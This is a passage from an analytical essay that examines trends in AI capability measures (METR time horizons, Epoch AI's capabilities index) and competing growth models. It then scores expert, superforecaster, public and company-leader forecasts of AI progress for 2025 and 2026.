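The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans to METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same error applies to every model, it shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by about five months. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

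### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI covers more kinds of task. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have scores on different benchmarks, because other models have scores on both benchmarks.

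The formula does not fix the units, since adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The index therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI now includes 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It also corrects for faulty questions, so if 40% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, a raw score of 45% counts as 75%.

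Epoch AI fits separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting models of the earlier, non-reasoning kind. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6, which adds up to 28 and 12 points over two years. Extending the slower line to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, and extending the faster one gives 168.

Ho and colleagues also found that the index closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. By their conversion, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every 3.8 months, and a rise of 6 points a year to one that doubles every nine months. But the two measures are not independent, because METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 benchmarks.

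### Finding the date of the break

Before fitting separate lines, Epoch AI looked for a break without specifying its date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took the 17 record-setting models among 149 released from December 2021 to December 2025, and fitted

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. The analysts tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

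A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analysts compared the two using AIC and BIC, criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When the analysts resampled the data 2,000 times, it scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The size and date of the change were less certain. The 90% interval was 1.3× to 3.1× for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

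Ho and colleagues ran a similar test and found a speed-up of 1.95×, just below the 2× they had set for declaring an acceleration. When they tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time, so a detection is only moderate evidence. If one period in five contains a real acceleration and the method catches all of them, only about 40% of its detections are real.

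The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the end of Epoch AI's interval. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points to a similar mismatch in the time horizons, where the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024. Part of the explanation may be that the two halves of a bent line have to meet, so the line cannot include a jump. The ECI trend for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the older line and rose faster. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A bent line will therefore put the change months too early, even if nothing changed until September. This does not fully explain the mismatch, since the post also notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on METR's faster trend.

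Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve only to the earlier data, predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. The best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index came from fitting separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a jump between them and the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

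The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

### Whether the trend has steepened again

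Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter reported two days later that it had scored 174 on the ECI, beating the previous record of 169, which GPT-6 Astra set in September. GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched the new record. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data from before 1 September, gave 168 for the week of Fable 5.2's release, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the range.

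From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose 11.5 points, or about 27 a year, nearly double the trend. But this rate is based on two models, and the 90% intervals for individual scores are often about three points either way. Adding GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 to the 13 models behind the trend raises the slope only from 14 to about 16 points a year. Time horizons show no second acceleration, since the reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January on its older tasks. Progress may have accelerated again, but the evidence is weaker than for the 2024 acceleration.

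A change in how Epoch AI estimates the index could also change these numbers. Alexander Barry, who has built a Bayesian version, announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that he would manage the index at Epoch AI from late May 2026. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values for each model and starts from prior assumptions. Those assumptions matter most for models with few scores, which are often the newest. Because the newest models are at the end of the trend line, changes to their values affect its slope most. To compare old and new values, forecasters would have to re-estimate every model by the same method.

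*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends Barry's version to four separate abilities. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which shifts the estimated dates when AI passes human levels by a few months to years.

### Continued exponential growth

METR interprets the trend as exponential growth in the time horizon. In its 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR forecast that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

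The time horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2029 if it doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour. Starting from a work week in September 2026, it would reach a working month in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and by the end of 2027 even at the old seven-month rate. Ho and colleagues similarly used their index to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. At the current rate, the horizon would reach 17 weeks almost a year earlier.

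Forecasts that assume exponential growth have worked well since 2024, provided they used the faster rate. Ho and colleagues note that such forecasts leave out what drives the trend, so they cannot anticipate a slowdown in compute or a speed-up in research. When they forecast their own index using only data from before September 2024, the result for the following year was slightly too low.

The trend may also apply mainly to work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where answers can be verified, and Epoch AI's three accelerating measures all lean towards programming and mathematics. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according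 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on software tasks is little help in predicting when models will get better at this kind of work.

### S-curves that flatten

In a February 2026 preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau just as well. They fitted a single S-curve to 15 record-setting models and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025, the point at which an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. The best horizons at the time were around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same task set in November 2025, a few days after the last model in their data.

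The fit was misleading partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. A 10% error on a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error on a four-minute horizon adds 0.16. A few recent models therefore determined almost the whole curve. METR also warns that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

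Their main model has two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability).

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve, and reasoning ability counts only for reasoning models. Base ability grew fastest in November 2024, and the model's estimate of the same point for reasoning was June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of about five hours in July 2026. Two months later, Astra's horizon was about eight times that, so both forecasts were far too low and there was no sign of a plateau.

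Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one passes its steepest point. In that simplified version, the growth rate of each S-curve falls throughout, so the yearly growth rate of the product can only fall. It therefore can't reproduce the shortening of the doubling time in 2024, which the two-part model can reproduce because reasoning enters as a new factor.

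They presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. They acknowledged that they had tested it only on the data used to fit it, that it had more parameters than METR's line, and that multiplying the two abilities was an assumption. Their predicted dates were wrong, but their broader point still holds. If growth comes from a series of breakthroughs, extending the line assumes that another will arrive in time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* made the related forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of compute. The doubling time reported in November 2026 shows little sign of this so far.

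### Growth tied to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from the fact that compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, the horizon rises as a power of effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the growth of compute used for experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

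growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

where both rates are yearly changes in the logarithm. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

In the paper's rough estimates for OpenAI, the horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, and algorithms improve 0.95 times as fast as experimental compute grows. This gives c = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or 0.89. If compute grows 4× a year, the horizon grows 3.4× a year and doubles about every seven months.

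OpenAI's spending projections implied that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. The model therefore predicted that a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

It is too early to test the projected slowdown, but the link between compute growth and horizon growth has not held. For the horizon to double every 3.6 months with c at 0.89, compute would have to grow almost 14× a year, but OpenAI's total computing power has grown about 4× a year. The horizon reached a work week about a year and a half earlier than it would have even on the seven-month trend. If the current rate lasts until spring 2027, the horizon will reach one month before the projected slowdown begins.

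Compute could still limit growth later, perhaps with a larger c since reasoning models arrived. Whitfill and colleagues checked their formula on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It fit well, except for a slight levelling off at the top. Allowing for this lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. They also assumed that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress, which rules out AI speeding up its own progress through research alone.

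### AI speeding up AI research

An appendix to the same paper shows how AI researchers could change the result. It lets algorithmic progress depend on labour as well as compute:

growth of algorithms = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of experimental compute + 0.67 × growth of research labour).

With compute growing 4× a year and staff 1.6×, the horizon doubles about every 8.6 months. If AI assistance made effective research labour grow 10× a year, the doubling time would fall to 5.6 months with the same growth in compute. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and the size of the real effect is the main uncertainty.

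METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index had sped up 1.9-fold, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence.

The ECI gives a similar figure. Anthropic's scores rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2, 1.8 times as fast. Some of the speedup was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 set the record. Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly, which could produce the same speedup without any help from AI researchers.

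Time horizons do not show a change of that size across the industry. If the doubling time had halved to about two months after October 2025, the record would have risen from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to around 150 hours by September 2026. It reached about 40 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 months, though the two horizons were measured on different tasks. A feedback loop strong enough to dominate progress should keep shortening the doubling time, and one faster year is not enough evidence to tell such a loop from another jump like the one in 2024.

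## Expert and crowd forecasts of 2025 and 2026 scored

Most people forecasting AI in 2025 expected progress to slow from the previous year's faster pace, and they underestimated test scores and revenue. Their forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate. Several company leaders made well-known predictions of faster progress than occurred.

The largest collection of these forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025.

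### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, whose participants were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, at most 21 experts answered the questions on computing.

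Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Participants see the latest figure and the rules for settling the answer, and for most quantities they give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The Institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accuracy. It calculates these with proper scoring rules, formulas under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. For a percentile, the usual penalty is

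τ × (x − q) if the outcome x is above the forecast q, and (1 − τ) × (q − x) if it is below,

where τ is 0.75 for the 75th percentile. A 75th percentile that is too low therefore costs three times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

To compare groups, the Institute takes the median answer at each percentile. It also fits a probability distribution to each person's answers and pools the results, so that

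total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means.

The two parts were almost equal for the experts. An expert who considered the others equally well informed should therefore have widened their own range by about 40%, because doubling a variance multiplies the standard deviation by √2.

People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group, such as a tendency for the most optimistic employees of AI companies to decline.

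The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts that allowed a comparison, and more in 21%. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69% and expected less progress in 26%. Economists and people in the AI industry gave similar answers, although economists are often thought to be more sceptical.

### The panel's forecasts and the outcomes

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared many of these forecasts with later results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had joined the panel in August 2025.

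| Quantity | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | close to experts | 27% | about 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | – | – | at least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
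| US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | close to experts | – | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The panel was told that the best score so far was 19%. The experts' 25th and 75th percentiles for the end of 2025 were 23% and 41%, and the outcome fell just inside the top of that range. It was above the public's range of 20% to 35%. Under the penalty formula, the experts' three percentiles received a total of 9.4 penalty points and the public's received 16.3.

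The experts' later forecasts did much worse. By September 2026, the best score had passed their median for 2027 and even their 75th percentile for 2030, which was 93%. Traders in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, a small prediction market that uses play money, were closer. In December 2024 they gave about a 20% chance that AI would reach 80% by the end of 2026. By July 2025 they gave a 57% chance, while the median expert expected a score of only 75% by the end of 2030. One small market is weak evidence for prediction markets as a method, but it shows that a better forecast was possible at the time.

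LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on its hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% before the Institute published the survey results. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

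Those percentages come from very few problems. According to the Institute's page, the test set had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd's figure means eight were solved, if it refers to the same set. The experts' forecast of 14%, equivalent to about two problems, was too low, but how much too low is uncertain because a score of five out of 15 has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

### The old trend in the time-horizon forecasts

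The panel's time-horizon question is the easiest to compare with a trend. The time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the time horizon would have to double every seven months. That was METR's original estimate of the doubling time, which later results had already shown to be too slow. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of about six.

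On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all of the increase that the experts expected by December had already happened.

The panel also estimated when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even the seven-month trend gives September 2027. The experts' two answers are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens to about three years after 2026. Some may have expected a sharp slowdown, but people may also forecast dates less carefully than quantities.

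### A low starting figure for AI at work

Most of the error in the forecast of AI use at work, which seems to be another underestimate, was in the data. The survey gave participants a figure of 2% for the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in September 2024. The median expert expected 4% by the end of 2025, with a range of 2.5% to 6%, and the outcome was 5.7%.

The researchers who made the starting estimate later revised it, and their new range for November 2024 has a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, use grew 1.4-fold in about a year, while the experts had expected it to double. Their forecast was still too low because it started from too low a figure.

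### A survey with more accurate forecasts

Another group predicted benchmark results much better. Early in 2025, the AI Digest newsletter asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
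|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second column includes results from OpenAI's o3, which were added to the survey several weeks after it opened, so some participants may not have seen them.

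The AI Digest group's FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. It was more accurate than the LEAP experts' forecast because the group's survey gave a higher starting score. Both groups expected progress at about the same rate. The AI Digest group expected a rise of 16 percentage points in a year, or 1.3 a month, and the LEAP experts expected 12 points in eight and a half months, or 1.4 a month.

The same group badly underestimated revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a yearly rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the corrected starting figure, but actual growth was about 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated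 starting figure accounts for about half the error.

Forecasters also overestimated public concern. The median forecaster predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors on research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

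LEAP's experts were less far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 of them in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

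*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, even with more recent information, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. This suggests that a few months before the Navier–Stokes solution, they were still giving little weight to the progress on FrontierMath. The forecast alone doesn't prove that they were poorly calibrated, because events with a 5% probability should happen one time in 20.

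### Halfway between two trends

Todd attributes his early errors to not knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or revert to the old one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and he says he also gave too little weight to a further acceleration.

For example, the old trend in the time horizon implies 11-fold growth over two years and the faster one implies 64-fold. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 27-fold, which would be too low by a factor of 2.4 if the faster trend continues and too high by the same factor if the old trend returns. Someone who considers the two equally likely may reasonably choose the midpoint, because it limits the worst error. But they should also give a range that includes both trends, and expect their midpoint forecasts to miss in the same direction on every question that depends on the same trend.

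Todd's other explanation is that he thought about scores in percentage points. When improvement is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had treated the rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%.

This is a mistake at low scores, but it explains little of the error on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to about 40% at the end of the year. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 62% for September 2026. Extending the same rise on a logit scale, which allows for slower gains near 100%, gives 67%. The actual score was 94%, so progress sped up on either scale.

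Todd may have judged one of his own forecasts too harshly. He writes that he expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and that this was more optimistic than most. But the panel's first survey covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026. A straight line between the experts' medians for 2025 and 2027 gives 43% for the end of 2026, which would make 32% a pessimistic forecast. He may have meant the end of 2025, for which the experts' median was 31%. In that case his forecast was about 8 points too low instead of more than 60. His forecast for 2030 was 97%, which was more optimistic than the experts' 75%.

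By his own count, three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and in the two that missed, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. One of the three, that leading AI companies would reach a yearly revenue rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too optimistic. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

### Company leaders and the economy

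The heads of AI companies mostly erred in the other direction. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed, along with Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site lists no author and had settled only five claims by August 2026. It also selects the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme.

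Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule is that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The rule is useful for short forecasts, but it would turn a three-year forecast into a range of three to nine years, which excludes very little. The deadline for Amodei's best-known forecast has not passed. In January 2025 he expected AI systems that were "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

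Most of LEAP's experts rejected such dates. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the question asked what the panel would say in 2030, not what would happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the "slow" scenario was too ambitious for a baseline, because it assumed progress in household robots that an optimistic Wall Street analyst expected only around 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after these criticisms, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. These problems make the 23% a poor measure of how far experts and company leaders disagree.

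Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. This was easier to forecast than the other outcomes, because national output and employment rarely change much in a year or two, and a forecast of no change would have done as well. The panel's longer-term forecast is more informative. The median expert expects American white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

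### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, was one of the most accurate bold forecasts. Todd cites the project's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between January and November 2028.

The average includes large errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Its forecast for the largest training run was several times too high. A single figure for pace also depends on which quantities it includes and how they are weighted.

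The scenario described the path its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later. The median for an uncertain date is normally later than the most likely date, because an event can be delayed for decades but can't happen earlier than today. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of about 2031 for human-level AI at the time of a post that Epoch AI quotes. Readers who take the year in the title as the authors' median will think later revisions were larger than they were.

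The dates have nevertheless moved both ways. In December 2025 the project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April model. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. In November 2026 the project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" moved the dates sharply earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the earliest forecast among them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

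Changing a forecast often is not a fault in itself. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate on average, nobody can predict the direction of the next change, because a predictable change is one the forecaster should make now. There is also a limit to how much the probability should move. If it starts at p, the squares of all the later changes, including the last one to 0 or 1, should on average add up to

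p × (1 − p).

For a forecast that starts at 20%, the limit on the sum of squared changes is 0.16. A single jump from 20% to 60% reaches that limit before the outcome is known. One such jump doesn't show that a forecaster is overreacting, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the limit is reacting to noise.

Too few of the AI Futures Project's dates have resolved for this test. Its revisions look more like learning than noise, since both large changes followed from new estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. But the dates therefore depend heavily on that speedup, which is difficult to measure. The November update relied mainly on evidence that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and it is hard to separate that effect from the company's rapid growth in computing power. Better data on the speedup could move the dates by years again.

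Other forecasters have had the opposite problem. They have repeatedly revised their forecasts in the same direction, which suggests that each revision was too small. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. In LEAP, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance in 2040 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. The median expert still expected human-level AI in about 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

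### Many errors from one surprise

Alexander writes that leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though he notes that some experts see no problem. One reason for doubt is that the errors are not independent. Epoch AI points out that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together. Revenue also grows when models improve, so a single advance can make forecasts of mathematics, programming and sales all wrong.

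Suppose n forecasts have errors of similar size and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Together they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasts are worth 1.6 and a hundred are worth 1.7. Adding more benchmarks therefore tells us almost nothing new about whether forecasters are biased. Forecasts from different years help more, and the 2022 tournament and the contests before it also underestimated AI. Even so, that amounts to a few surprises, not dozens.

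Scoring forecasts before their dates arrive also biases the results toward underestimates. Suppose a panel makes 100 forecasts of the best scores in 2030, half of them too high and half too low. By the end of 2026, AI may already have passed 20 of them. A reviewer would then find 20 underestimates and no overestimates, because nobody can show that a forecast for 2030 was too high until 2030. Todd's comparisons for revenue, the time horizon and FrontierMath in 2030 all score forecasts early in this way. The forecasts for the end of 2025 were scored after their date had passed, and their errors were much smaller.

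The results also depend on which questions are asked. LEAP takes its questions from research papers, prediction sites, AI leaders' public writings and its own members' suggestions. The AI Digest survey was designed to track the view of the future in *AI 2027*, so about half its questions covered benchmarks related to AI research. People who follow AI closely tend to ask about what they expect to change. Benchmark designers also prefer tests that are difficult for current models but not hopeless, and Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years. A list of such tests will therefore show more fast improvement than AI's effects as a whole.

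### Whether bolder forecasters are better

On this record, people who expected faster progress usually did better, but that doesn't show that they had better judgement, because many correct forecasts could all come from a single correct guess that the fast trend would continue. A forecaster who always extends the fast trend will do better on every question than one who always takes the midpoint while the trend lasts, and worse on every question if it ends.

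The AI Digest survey allows a fairer test, because Epoch AI compared people within the same group. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' greater optimism in its 2022 tournament made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

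Superforecasters have not always been the most cautious group. In spring 2026 they expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that they were also the most optimistic group about AI's forecasting ability, and that their median forecast for when AI would beat them on a standard test was 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems had roughly matched them by July 2026, although the results did not show that AI was ahead.

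Driverless taxis will provide a more independent test. Murphy and colleagues estimate that these taxis made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median forecasts for 2027 were 7% from experts, 5% from the public and 2% from superforecasters. The share would have to grow 26-fold to reach the experts' figure and about sevenfold to reach the superforecasters'. The result will depend on vehicle production, regulation and winter weather as well as on better AI models.
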